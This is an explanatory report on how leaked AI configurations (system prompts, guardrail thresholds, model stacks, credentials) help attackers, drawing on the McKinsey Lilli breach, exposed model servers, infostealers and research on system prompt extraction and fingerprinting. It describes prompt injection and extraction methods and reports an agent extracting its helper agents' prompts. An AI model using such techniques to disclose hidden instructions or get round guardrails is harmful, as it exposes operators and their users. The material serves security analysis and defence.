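# Leaked AI Configurations and Supply-Chain Risk: What System Prompts, Guardrail Settings and Fine-Tuning Details Tell an Attacker

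## What is in an AI system's configuration, and who supplies the parts?

An AI system's configuration is everything that determines how the deployed system behaves, apart from the weights of its base model (the billions of numbers set during training). It includes the instructions the model receives, the filters around it, any extra training, the tools it can use, the software packages it runs on and the network addresses of its services. If a configuration leaks, outsiders may learn what an assistant refuses to do, which filters it uses and which other firms it relies on. How much this helps an attacker depends on which parts leak.

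Many parts of an AI system's configuration come from outside the organisation that runs it. The AI supply chain is the set of outside models, datasets, packages, tools, services and contractors on which a system depends. For most operators, the main one is the model. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that run AI agents, which are systems where a language model uses tools and takes several steps towards a goal. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 17 of the 20 used closed models, whose suppliers keep the weights private. It also reports that 70% of teams prompt an off-the-shelf model without changing its weights. The sample draws heavily on the researchers' professional networks, so these shares are rough, but the reliance on outside models is clear.

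### A bank's assistant

An invented example makes the parts easier to keep apart. Suppose a bank offers its customers a chat assistant that answers questions and makes transfers. Six entries from its configuration might look like this:

| Part | Setting | Usual supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rule | Refuse transfers above €5,000 a day and refer the customer to a branch | The bank's own product team |
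| Guardrail | Block any message with a harm score of 0.80 or more | A cloud or security firm supplies the classifier; the bank picks the threshold |
| Model | Fine-tuned on old customer chats from Larkspur-8B, an invented open-weight model | An AI developer supplies the base; the bank or a contractor tunes it |
| Tool | A transfer function, with a secret key that the payments system accepts | The bank's payments team or an outside payments firm |
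| Package list | 140 public packages and one internal package, `bank-ledger-client` | Open-source projects, plus the bank for its own package |
| Endpoint name | `assist-staging-2`, a test copy of the assistant | A cloud host runs it; the bank names it |

The first row is based on an example in OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in a security foundation's list of risks. The example is a hypothetical banking chatbot whose instructions contain a $5,000 daily limit.

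### One request, step by step

A customer asks the assistant to send €8,000 to a landlord today.

The bank writes the system prompt: the operator's standing instructions, which the application gives the model before the customer's messages. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, sort the contents of these prompts into five kinds: a role to play, formatting rules, descriptions of tools, reasoning steps and safety rules. A prompt that only sets a role takes about 100 tokens (the word fragments that models read), while some that they collected from commercial services run to 4,000 or more. Prompt length is a poor guide to how much a system does. *Arbiter* (2026) compares three coding assistants and counts 1,490 lines of system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Code, 298 for OpenAI's Codex CLI and 245 for Google's Gemini CLI. It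 attributes the gap to how much each vendor leaves to tool definitions, training or program code.

The customer's message then goes to the input guardrail. A guardrail is a filter or classifier outside the main model that checks inputs or outputs and can block them. In the simplest design, the classifier gives each message x a harm score p(x), and the guardrail blocks the message if p(x) ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold the operator sets. The bank's τ is 0.80. A lower value would block more harmful messages, but also more messages from innocent customers.

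Other designs use more thresholds. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tests a classifier called Jev and includes a tiered version with two thresholds for incoming messages. The gate blocks messages that score at or above the upper threshold and passes those below the lower one with no later review. For messages in between, the model writes an answer, Jev scores it, and the gate blocks it if the score is 0.50 or more. Without the gate, the main model answered 774 of the test prompts. With thresholds of 0.30 and 0.90, the tiered gate would block 481 of those outright, pass 214 unreviewed and send only 79 to the second check.

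Production systems usually stack several filters. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), they commonly start with a filter for fixed patterns that needs little computing power, then use a classifier such as Llama Guard, then check business rules and output format. Operators can get much of this from outside providers. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, a paid layer with documented harm categories and thresholds, and OpenAI's free moderation service. Google's Vertex AI offers five blocking levels for each of four harm categories, plus some filters that the customer cannot change. The available settings for filters of this kind are public, so a leak would add only which settings the bank chose.

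Guardrail rules that a company writes for itself are more specific to that company. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Uber, describes a guardrail that uses an allowlist and a blocklist, which describe the kinds of request an assistant should handle or reject. To draft the allowlist, the team has a language model read the assistant's code, tools and system prompt, so the finished list is something like a summary of the whole assistant. On the team's own benchmark, this guardrail approved 4.7% of the cases it should have stopped, compared with 25.0% for a generic one.

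If the message passes, the application searches a store of documents and gives the model the best matches along with the question. This step is called retrieval-augmented generation. The bank chooses the documents, which are mostly its own, and the search software often comes from a vendor. In this example, the search finds the page on transfer limits.

The application now joins the system prompt, the retrieved page and the customer's message into one text, which creates the weakness behind many attacks on such systems. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, explains that a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. Text the operator meant as data can therefore work as a command. The taxonomy compares this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which text typed into a web form runs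 as database commands.

In prompt injection, an attacker exploits the shared channel by placing text in the model's input so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the operator's. In the direct form, the attacker is the user. In the indirect form, the attacker plants the text in a document or web page that the system later reads, and the victim is often the user. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get round restrictions on what the model may produce. The terms overlap, and writers often fail to distinguish them. A customer might use the same trick to talk the bank's assistant out of its transfer rule, which is direct prompt injection, and to get it to write malware, which is a jailbreak.

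Next the main model reads the combined text. The bank's version was fine-tuned, meaning that an existing model was trained further on a smaller dataset for a particular use. The base model is open-weight, so anyone can download it. Many systems run several models, and the full set, with versions, roles and hosting, is called the model stack. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 59% of deployed agents used more than one model. One reason is cost, since a small model can handle the easy work. Another is that a new model version can break prompts that worked with the old one, so some teams keep both running.

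The model can only request a transfer, by writing a structured request that names the transfer function and the amount. Ordinary program code then carries out the request using the secret key. The bank configures which tools exist, how the prompt describes them, what each may do and which credential each uses. Unlike everything else in the table, the key may grant access to whoever holds it, without their having to trick the model. OWASP advises operators to store credentials in systems that the model does not directly access, rather than in the system prompt.

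If the payments code also checks the limit, a model that ignores its instructions still cannot send the €8,000. If the prompt rule is the only check, a successful prompt injection is enough to send it. The wording of the rule doesn't show whether the code has its own check, so someone who has read only the prompt would have to find out by trying.

In this case the model follows its rule and drafts a refusal. An output guardrail checks the draft before the customer sees it, often using a classifier from the same supplier as the input check. The guardrail may have less context than expected. In the test above, Jev received the model's answer without the question. Pal and colleagues point out that both guardrails must finish before the conversation can continue, so every extra check makes the customer wait longer.

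All these steps rely on packages and endpoints. A package is a bundle of reusable code, and it often depends on other packages. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,859 applications on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and applications. The applications' files listed 6,089 package versions, which brought in another 2,773. The paper also counts 109,211 models, but the applications link directly to only 2,975 of them. The researchers' crawler then traced both the models these were fine-tuned from and the models fine-tuned from them, so many of the rest may be later offshoots that no application in the study depends on.

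### What an attacker can know

The customer in this story saw one refusal but not the system that produced it. Li and colleagues write the situation as y = f(LLM(x | θ)). The user sends x, the model answers under the system prompt θ, and f removes whatever the service hides before the user sees y. In a plain chatbot f removes nothing, but in an agent it may remove the reasoning and the tool calls, leaving only an action on a screen.

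Someone who can only send x and observe y has black-box knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues define white-box knowledge as full knowledge of the system, including its training data and model architecture. Their definition also covers an attacker who knows the defences and adapts to them. Grey-box knowledge is anything between the two. Most leaks move an attacker from black-box to grey-box knowledge. Someone who has read all six rows of the bank's table still lacks the tuned weights, though the model row comes close to giving white-box knowledge because anyone can download and study the parent model. Li and colleagues use the term more loosely when they call an extracted prompt a "white-box proxy".

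The grades matter for interpreting test results. Pal and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot see system prompts, tool interactions or the logic that connects the components. Their 4.7% figure therefore applies to attackers without that access, and is weak evidence of how the guardrail would hold up against someone who had read its lists.

An attacker without a leak may try prompt extraction, which means recovering a hidden system prompt by questioning the system or studying its answers. Li and colleagues measure how useful the extracted prompt is by its adversarial utility, which is the attack success rate with the prompt minus the rate without it. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach their goal in a given test. If an injection worked in 30% of attempts without the prompt and 45% with it, the utility would be 15 percentage points. Even an accurate copy of a prompt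 can have a utility of zero, if using it leaves the success rate unchanged.

### Reading a configuration and changing it

Reading a configuration is a loss of confidentiality, while changing it is a loss of integrity. Vassilev and colleagues class the first as "privacy", as is customary in their field. If someone reads the bank's threshold of 0.80, the guardrail still works as before for every customer. Raising the threshold to 1.00 almost entirely disables the guardrail for everyone, though the assistant may look perfectly normal. The same distinction applies to each row. For example, reading the name of a package is harmless until somebody manages to replace the package.

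A single break-in can let an attacker both read and change a configuration, as researchers reported of Lilli, the consulting firm McKinsey's internal assistant. Reading a configuration can also help an attacker change it later through a supplier.

### Two links between leaks and suppliers

OWASP lists system prompt leakage and supply-chain weaknesses as separate risks, but they meet in two places.

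Any supplier that holds a copy of its customer's configuration can leak it, however careful the other suppliers are. The bank's guardrail vendor may store its thresholds, the cloud host runs its test endpoint, and a contractor who tuned the model has probably seen the old customer chats. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, published jointly by New Zealand's cyber security centre and agencies in seven other countries, warns that a provider can pass on weaknesses from its own suppliers, from an incident at the provider itself or from resources it shares among customers. The guidance also cites a survey in which most organisations had suffered AI-related data leaks, but it neither names the survey nor says what counted as a leak, so the figure is weak evidence.

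A leaked configuration shows an attacker which suppliers to target, which outsiders otherwise have trouble finding out. Ma and colleagues examined 3,859 applications on a public site and found the models stated for only 2,008 and datasets mentioned for 308. One name can lead to several more. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) traces a single project to two fine-tuned models, and from those to the two datasets behind them, each of which someone could tamper with.

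The name in the bank's package row may be enough for an attacker to use. `bank-ledger-client` gives no access by itself, but it makes dependency confusion possible, in which an attacker publishes a package under an internal package's name so that build tools fetch the attacker's copy. Defenders need the same names. Under the joint guidance, organisations should keep an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of the models, datasets and software in a system. The bank needs that inventory to find out whether a compromised package affects it, but an intruder who copies the file also gets the bank's supplier list.

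## How do configurations get out?

The bank's configuration would be stored in several places. The transfer rule might be in a database, the package list in a code repository, and the secret key in a settings file on a developer's laptop. An intruder who gains access to one of these places can read the exact text stored there without querying the assistant, whereas prompt extraction may recover only part of the wording.

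### A flaw in the application: McKinsey's Lilli

McKinsey launched Lilli in 2023 as a chat and document-search assistant for its staff of more than 43,000. On 28 February 2026, CodeWall, a startup that sells automated security testing, set an AI agent to attack Lilli. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* is the main account of what followed.

The agent started with a domain name and no login. It found public documentation for Lilli's API, which described over 200 endpoints, and 22 of these answered requests without checking who sent them. One of the 22, which saved users' search queries to the database, had a SQL injection flaw. The application handled the values in each request safely but copied the field names straight into its database commands, so an outsider could alter those commands. CodeWall says that within two hours the agent could read and write the entire production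 database. Its founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the attack used $20 worth of tokens.

CodeWall counted 46.5 million chat messages, 57,000 user accounts and 728,000 files in the database. The agent also reached 3.68 million passages from the documents that Lilli searches, along with their storage locations. CodeWall also counted 95 configurations across 12 model types, and says they revealed Lilli's instructions, its guardrails and the full model stack, including fine-tuned models and deployment details. Anyone who read them would have had grey-box knowledge of most of the system.

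McKinsey had already made public some of the technology behind Lilli. In early 2025, the company's technology chief told The Stack that Lilli used OpenAI models to index and describe documents, and a tool from Cohere, another AI firm, to reorder search results. An attacker would have learned more from the prompts, the guardrail rules and the details of the fine-tuned models.

CodeWall says Lilli's system prompts were in the same database. Its most serious claim is that an attacker could therefore have rewritten them with one command, without releasing new code. The altered assistant might then have given consultants bad financial advice, included confidential information in its answers or stopped following its safety rules. CodeWall does not claim that its agent changed any prompt, and describes the testing as verification only.

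It is unclear how many prompts the agent could have changed. CodeWall lists the 95 configurations among its findings "beyond the database" but places the system prompts inside the database. A security director quoted by The Stack merges the two claims by referring to 95 writable system prompts. CodeWall also says that changing a prompt leaves no log trail. Edward Kiledjian, a security analyst, disputes this in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform. Here’s what holds up* (2026). He points out that a company that audits its database or keeps old versions of its prompts may well notice the change.

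CodeWall emailed McKinsey on 1 March. The next day McKinsey closed the open endpoints, blocked the public documentation and took a development environment offline. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), dated 11 March, confirms the vulnerability and says the company fixed it within hours. It adds that an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party accessed client data or confidential client information. The statement does not mention prompts, guardrails or model settings, so it neither supports nor contradicts the claim about the 95 configurations.

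The two accounts may both be true. Kiledjian argues that CodeWall blurs the distinction between what the agent could have reached, what it opened and what it copied. CodeWall's large totals may count database rows that the agent never read. One example is its figure of 728,000 files. SmarterX relays a *Financial Times* report in which a source close to McKinsey said the agent reached only the file names, because the files were stored elsewhere. CodeWall, however, mentions a direct download address for anyone who knew where to look.

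CodeWall has published no screenshots, file hashes or copies of the requests its agent sent. *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours*, published by The Decoder, points out that CodeWall also had a commercial reason to make the break-in sound impressive. In CodeWall's favour, Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team proofread and amended the post before publication, which would have given them a chance to object to the numbers, but we have only his word for this. McKinsey confirmed a serious flaw, so that claim is well supported, but the 95 configurations and the writable prompts rest on CodeWall's account alone.

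Michael D'Angelo, technology chief of the AI testing company Promptfoo, argues in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that the Lilli breach was an ordinary security failure that happened to reach an AI system. The agent got in through public documentation, missing login checks and unsafe database commands, and never had to trick the model. It could then read individual employees' search histories because the application did not check who was asking for each record.

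Kiledjian reaches the same conclusion, and the evidence favours it. These mistakes would have exposed any company database, and McKinsey closed the hole with ordinary repairs. But the AI changed the damage an attacker could do. If an assistant's prompts are editable rows in a database, anyone who can write to the database can change what the assistant tells every employee.

None of these accounts reports a later attack that used Lilli's prompts or settings. The case is good evidence that a common kind of flaw can expose a whole configuration at once, but it doesn't show how much that configuration would have helped an attacker.

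### Servers open to the internet

An operator can also expose a model server by changing a single setting. Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware, by default accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. An operator who wants to reach it from elsewhere can open it to the whole internet, often without requiring a password.

SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security firm, and Censys, a company that scans the internet, searched for such machines over 293 days. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, which The Hacker News (2026) covered in January, counted 175,108 of them across 130 countries. Far fewer are open at any one time. The scans picked up 36% of the hosts only once, while the 13% that appeared more than 100 times accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. Censys' *Ollama Drama* counted about 21,100 hosts on one day in September 2025, roughly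 an eighth of the 293-day total.

Anyone who found one of these servers could query it for its models' families, sizes, compression formats and capabilities. On 48% of hosts, there were models that could use tools, and on 22% there were models that could interpret images. Some servers also returned their system prompts. On at least 201 hosts, SentinelLABS found prompts from standard templates written to make the model ignore its safety rules. It treats 201 as a minimum because it could see only the prompts that servers returned, and it does not say how many hosts revealed a prompt of any kind.

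SentinelLABS takes the 48% tool figure as a sign that these systems can run code and reach other software. That may overstate what they can do, since some may have no software connected to carry out the model's requests.

The models on these servers would seldom surprise an attacker. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three most common families however SentinelLABS weighted the data, and 72% of the compression formats it saw were the same 4-bit type. Many of the machines probably don't belong to companies, since 56% were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers. The total of 175,108 hosts is therefore a poor estimate of how many business configurations are exposed. For many owners, the more immediate problem is that strangers can run jobs on the hardware while the owner pays for the electricity.

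### Secrets in public code

Developers sometimes publish parts of a configuration themselves, usually in code on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing software. Wiz, a cloud security firm, looked for leaked credentials from companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI firms. It left out the few with no presence on GitHub. According to Wiz's *Exposure Report*, 65% of the rest had leaked at least one secret that Wiz could verify. SecureWorld covered the study in November 2025 in *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds*.

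Besides the companies' current code, Wiz searched old versions, deleted copies, logs from automated builds, and the personal repositories of employees and contributors. One company with no public repositories and only 14 members on GitHub still had a leak. A narrower search would have produced a lower figure than 65%, but an attacker has no reason to limit the search to current code.

At one company, which Wiz does not name, a leaked token in a deleted copy of a repository gave access to about 1,000 private models on Hugging Face. Other keys leaked by the company's employees exposed the training data of many private models through Weights & Biases. The Lilli configurations would only have described such models and data. Someone who has a model's weights and training data has close to white-box knowledge of it. At LangChain, which makes software for building AI applications, anyone with the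 leaked keys could list the organisation's members.

Wiz describes what an attacker could do with the keys but reports no case in which a criminal had used one. Almost half of its warnings either failed to reach the affected company or got no reply.

More recently, developers have made the same mistake in the settings files of AI tools. Many assistants connect to their tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and a settings file lists the tool servers the assistant may use. Developers often put the keys for those servers in the same file. Wiz found a high-tier key belonging to ElevenLabs, a voice-generation company, in one such file.

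GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), from a firm that sells tools for finding leaked credentials, counts 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 (8.8%) were valid. GitGuardian partly blames popular setup guides, which often tell developers to paste keys directly into these files.

A file like this exposes a key and a partial list of the assistant's tools. The owner can revoke the key as soon as someone notices the leak, but the list stays accurate until the owner changes the system, which may take much longer.

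### Instruction files inside a released app

Companies can also ship part of a configuration to their customers by accident. In spring 2026, Apple reportedly left two internal CLAUDE.md files in version 5.13 of its Apple Support app. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, reads instructions from such files at the start of each session. The developer Aaron Perris noticed the files and posted screenshots. According to AI Beat (2026), a blog, Apple issued a fix within hours. BeInCrypto's *Apple Is Using Claude Inside the Company Workflow, Leaked Documents Show* also traces the story to Perris's posts, so the two reports are not independent evidence.

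Files of this type tell a coding assistant how to work on a project, not how to answer the app's users. According to AI Beat, they usually cover a project's structure, naming conventions and preferred software libraries. An outsider who read Apple's files could have learned a little about how the company builds the app, and that some of its developers apparently use Anthropic's product. The accidental release of Claude Code's own source code, covered in a later section, was a much larger leak through the same route.

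### Settings stolen from developers' machines

Coding assistants and personal agents keep many of their settings on the user's own computer, where malware can reach them. The malware is usually an infostealer, a program that copies passwords, login cookies and other useful files from an infected computer and sends them to a criminal.

Hudson Rock, a company that tracks infostealers, documented one that copied the settings of OpenClaw, a personal AI agent. The Hacker News (2026) reported the theft in February. There was only one victim, but the malware took almost everything that defined the agent:

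| Stolen file | Contents | Possible use, according to Hudson Rock |
|---|---|---|
| `openclaw.json` | Email address, folder path and access token | Connect to the agent from outside, if its port is open, or pose as the user's software |
| `device.json` | The device's private key | Sign messages as the victim's device |
| `soul.md` | The agent's instructions and limits | Learn how freely the agent acts |
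| `AGENTS.md` and `MEMORY.md` | The agent's stored context, probably including private messages and calendar entries | Build a picture of the victim's life |

The last column describes risks, and Hudson Rock does not report that anyone exploited them. The malware had no component made for OpenClaw and collected files by matching certain extensions and folder names, so the thief may not have been looking for an AI agent. Hudson Rock predicted that criminals would soon build components specifically for AI agents.

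By October 2026, infostealers were targeting AI tools. *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) reports a warning from the security firm Symantec that new versions of Aoki can steal keys and tokens from several coding assistants, including Claude and Gemini. A week later, *Alerte, un nouvel infostealer s’intéresse grandement à vos comptes et sessions Claude* (Boero, 2026) described a program that another firm, Check Point, calls Aokigahara. Judging by the name, it may be the same malware. It looks for logins to Claude, ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, as well as cloud accounts and developers' secrets.

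Criminals have already gained financially from stolen access of this kind. Arntz (2026), in *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense*, reports Anthropic's warning that thieves are stealing the cookies that keep people logged in to Claude and using the accounts at the victims' expense. These thefts require no knowledge of how an assistant is configured, so they are evidence that credentials are valuable, but not much evidence about the value of prompts or settings.

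An attack on 29 October 2026 is more informative because the attacker collected configuration details separately from secrets. Someone had put a tampered version of the Claude Code extension on Open VSX, a marketplace of extensions for code editors such as Cursor and Windsurf. *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an analysis by Phorion, a security firm that specialises in Apple computers. The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. It tried to give the attacker lasting remote access to the machine and sent back the username, the working folder and other details.

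It also sent the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables (settings that programs read from the operating system) whose names suggested they held passwords, keys or tokens. Phorion's chief executive, Calum Hall, said that even without the values, the attacker could use the names to tell which machines held cloud credentials and which to go after first. Phorion's analysis of the code doesn't cover what the attacker later did with the names.

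Cursor says the bad version was available in its editor's marketplace for about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 users. The backdoor probably worked on fewer machines, because it depended on a remote-login service that the extension usually lacked the rights to turn on. Cursor has no evidence that the attacker altered Anthropic's official copies. A developer could therefore have lost these details by installing what looked like a routine update to a well-known tool.

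### Copies held by AI providers

An operator that uses an outside model sends its system prompt to the provider with each customer's message, and any reseller in between also handles the prompt.

Researchers at the security firm Dragos, led by HD Moore, tested how well providers protect the text they receive. From July to November 2026, they sent providers nearly two million prompts containing bait, such as fake passwords, cloud keys and web addresses. No legitimate system would use the bait, so any attempt to use it meant that somebody had seen the prompt. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that data from at least three providers got out. In the largest case, thieves obtained a couple of hundred bait keys for Amazon's cloud, tried some within hours, and then used them for tens of thousands of requests.

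Other prompts leaked without a break-in. Several resellers on a marketplace for AI models could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools. Some prompts that researchers sent to US providers ended up with Chinese AI organisations, and one bait link appeared in a company's internal chat in China. Even a setting meant to prevent data retention did not always work.

Dragos planted its bait in test prompts and did not track real system prompts. But the providers processed the test prompts alongside real customers' requests, and Cybernews considers it almost certain that the thieves copied the customers' requests too. Any such request would have included the operator's system prompt. Copies held by contractors can also leak, as in the breach of Mercor, a firm that supplies training data to AI developers (covered in a later section).

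## How much can an outsider learn without a breach?

An ordinary customer of the bank can use its chat window but has no copy of the stored configuration. Because the configuration shapes every answer, though, a patient customer can infer some of the settings. For example, asking for transfers of different sizes would soon reveal a limit of about €5,000.

An outsider can get a model to reveal its instructions, reconstruct them from its ordinary answers, or identify the underlying model from its behaviour. All three methods work without knowledge of the system's internals, but they produce guesses that the outsider usually can't check.

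### Getting a model to disclose its instructions

Since a model receives the system prompt and the user's message as one text, it can repeat either. Developers train models to refuse requests for the prompt, but the training has gaps. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) groups extraction techniques by the gap they exploit. Some put the request in an unusual form that the refusal training didn't cover. Others offer a reason to comply, so that the model's training to be helpful outweighs its training to keep the prompt private. An attacker can also spread the request over several messages that each look harmless.

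The researchers built a coding agent that chooses among 28 techniques. Half need only one message, and the other half need a longer conversation. The agent starts with no knowledge of its target. It favours techniques that have already worked on that target, but also gives a bonus to those it has seldom tried.

The researchers began with Claude Code, which has a main agent and several helper agents with prompts of their own. The main agent disclosed its prompt on request. The helpers refused at first, but the main agent then used extraction techniques to get their prompts too. The five extracted prompts totaled 6,973 tokens.

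In January 2026, the researchers tested 41 commercially available models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models. Only 12 of the 41 were closed. The agent had 20 attempts at each model. The researchers counted all 41 as extracted, 33 with a single request and the other eight, mostly GPT models, through a longer conversation.

### Why agreement is weaker than a match

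For most of these models, the researchers had no true prompt to compare with the extracted one. They compared each model's answers with one another instead. An embedding model turned each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two texts A and B is the cosine of the angle between their vectors e_A and e_B:

sim(A, B) = (e_A · e_B) / (‖e_A‖ ‖e_B‖)

A similarity of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The consistency score is the average of two such similarities, one between answers to the same technique used twice and one between answers to different techniques. An extraction counted as successful if this average was 0.7 or more.

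The 100% success rate depends heavily on that threshold, falling to 90.2% at 0.75, 73.2% at 0.80 and 46.3% at 0.85. The paper's records are also inconsistent. According to one caption, the researchers recorded the same-technique score for only two models, but the table below it gives one for all 41.

More basically, a model can give the same uninformative answer many times. In Zheng and colleagues' worked example, two answers both include the name of the company that made the model, the principles of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and a statement that the model declines harmful requests. They score 0.891, yet almost any modern assistant could have produced either one. The researchers rate 68% of their extractions as "weak semantic", meaning a basic identity and generic guidelines like these. Another 29% contained specific rules, and only one model, Grok, returned the actual text of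 a prompt.

A model can also be consistently wrong about who developed it. Of the 41 models, 11 named the wrong developer, and six of those never gave the correct name with any technique the researchers tried.

In tests with a known prompt, the consistency score correlated strongly (0.94) with similarity to the true text. This makes the score a reasonable guide when there is a prompt to find, but the tests don't show what it means for a model that has none.

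The researchers could check a few extractions against outside text. The best match was for the Claude Code helper that explores files. Piebald AI had already obtained that prompt by decompiling the released software, and the extracted version scored 0.94 against it. The wording differed, but both versions banned creating, changing or deleting files. Questioning can therefore recover the substance of a real prompt, though this was a single prompt of about 440 tokens from a product that had little resistance to extraction.

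Other checks gave lower scores. The extraction from Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.89 against the prompt its developer, xAI, had published. Extractions from two coding assistants with public source code scored 0.872 for Google's Gemini CLI and 0.671 for OpenAI's Codex CLI.

The elaborate techniques may add less than the headline result suggests. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 a known prompt, a plain request recovered a version with a similarity of 0.80, and repeating the request didn't help. The full agent scored slightly lower with three attempts (0.76) and higher with ten (0.89).

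### Did the models have a hidden prompt at all?

A finished product such as Claude Code comes with a system prompt. A developer who calls a model through its API normally supplies one, and if they leave it blank, there may be no hidden instructions to extract. Some providers may add their own instructions, but Zheng and colleagues do not show which of the 41 models had any.

A model without a system prompt can still answer questions about its guidelines by describing how it was trained to behave. Much of what the researchers collected looks like this kind of description. Across the 41 models and five Claude Code agents, 96% of the extracted prompts mentioned avoiding harm and 91% mentioned being helpful, which are standard aims of training. Claude Opus 4.5 shared its principles but denied having a document it could quote. The researchers still counted its later, fuller description as an extraction.

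Grok is the most likely to have a real hidden prompt at the API, because it returned tagged text that closely matched the version xAI had published. But the model may have learned that text during training, since it was already online.

The paper therefore has mixed evidence for its conclusion that operators should treat system prompts as effectively public. The results for products with known prompts support it fairly well. The results for the bare models mostly show that a model produces much the same description of its guidelines each time.

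### Reconstructing instructions from ordinary answers

An outsider can try to reconstruct a system prompt without asking for it, which leaves the model no such request to refuse. Li and colleagues compare several methods of this kind. One, output2prompt, sends the service fixed questions and uses a trained model to guess the instructions behind the answers. PRSA identifies the type of service and imitates its style and tone. T-GPS drafts a prompt and repeatedly revises it to behave more like the original.

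The researchers' own method, ExtraHerO, combines reconstructing a system prompt with trying to get the model to disclose it. It starts with the usual outline of a system prompt, sends questions about one part at a time and uses the answers to fill in the outline. It stops when further questions add little.

One test prompt listed three tools for a warehouse assistant and required it to forecast demand whenever stock fell below 10 units. PRSA produced a vague template for describing an assistant, with blanks in place of the details. ExtraHerO recovered all three tool names and the 10-unit rule, but it also added duties that were not in the prompt, such as considering supplier reliability and regulatory compliance. An attacker who saw only the reconstruction could not have told the real rules from the invented ones.

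Many studies score a reconstruction by counting the words it shares with the original, but this can rank a wrong version above a correct one. Li and colleagues give the example of an instruction to read a user's calendar and summarise the coming meetings. A version that tells the agent to refuse each of those steps scores 84.00 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, a common measure of overlap, while a correct version in different words scores 27.27.

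Sentence similarity, which compares vectors as in *Just Ask*, is less sensitive to exact wording but can score a failed extraction highly. One attack on the warehouse assistant got back only a blank stock report in the required format. The report scored 82.91, just below ExtraHerO's 85.24, because it shared so much vocabulary with the system prompt.

The researchers therefore added a measure of structural keywords. A language model lists the important terms in the true prompt, such as roles, tool names and defined concepts, and the score is the percentage of those terms that appear in the extracted prompt. On this measure the blank report scored 42.85 and ExtraHerO scored 100. Invented content doesn't lower this score, so ExtraHerO's extra duties didn't affect its result.

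Using 150 prompts on GPT-4o, the researchers compared the methods on both measures:

| Method | Sentence similarity | Structural keywords recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Simple direct requests | 49.82 | 16.53% |
| output2prompt | 41.01 | 0.34% |
| PRSA | 62.57 | 4.79% |
| T-GPS | 58.53 | 10.38% |
| ExtraHerO | 75.07 | 30.89% |

PRSA scores higher than simple requests on similarity but recovers far fewer keywords. Ordinary answers seem to reveal an assistant's purpose, but not the names and rules that make its prompt distinctive. Even ExtraHerO missed more than two thirds of the keywords on average.

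The results varied even more on six agents that operate phones, browsers and computers. These agents hide most of their reasoning, and the other methods usually recovered no keywords, while ExtraHerO recovered between 4% and 77% of them. It did worst on SeeAct, a web agent with very long tool descriptions. Poor reconstructions can still help an attacker, since even the weakest ones made a later attack on the chatbot more successful (see the next section).

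### Identifying the underlying model

Asking an application which model it uses is the simplest way to find out, but the answer is unreliable. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, Step3, a model from the Chinese company StepFun, named three different developers depending on how it was asked. Microsoft's Phi-4 usually identified itself correctly but once said it came from OpenAI. The researchers attribute such errors to training on other models' output. An operator can also tell its assistant to use a brand name.

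Model fingerprinting identifies the model behind a system from its behaviour. Models differ in their phrasing, formatting, refusals and typical mistakes. An investigator puts the same questions to the unknown system and to many known models, then looks for the known model whose answers are most similar. Anyone can collect these reference answers from open-weight models and from closed models that providers sell access to.

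The best match may be wrong. If the true model is missing from the collection, the comparison can only identify a similar one. A long system prompt can change an assistant's tone, and an application with several models may not use the same one for every answer. Models trained on a rival's output will also be harder to tell apart if they pick up its habits as well as its name.

Fine-tuning adds another difficulty, because no public model would exactly match the bank's tuned version. The assistant might still resemble Larkspur-8B enough for an outsider to recognise its model family without learning what the bank trained it to do.

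### Why two tests of the same defence seem to disagree

The easiest defence is to add a sentence to the system prompt that forbids the model to reveal the prompt. Two studies appear to reach opposite conclusions about how well this works.

Zheng and colleagues gave known prompts to four leading models and measured the similarity between each prompt and what their agent extracted. Without a defence, the average similarity was 0.719. A sentence telling the model not to share its configuration reduced it by 6.0%, to 0.676. A much longer instruction, which described known extraction techniques and told the model how to respond, reduced it by 18.4%, to 0.587. For Claude Opus 4.5, the short instruction slightly increased the similarity.

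Li and colleagues tested a plain instruction as a defense against ExtraHerO. With the instruction, the share of structural keywords recovered fell by about 71%, from 49.90% to 14.60%, but sentence similarity fell by only about 11%, from 81.41 to 72.64.

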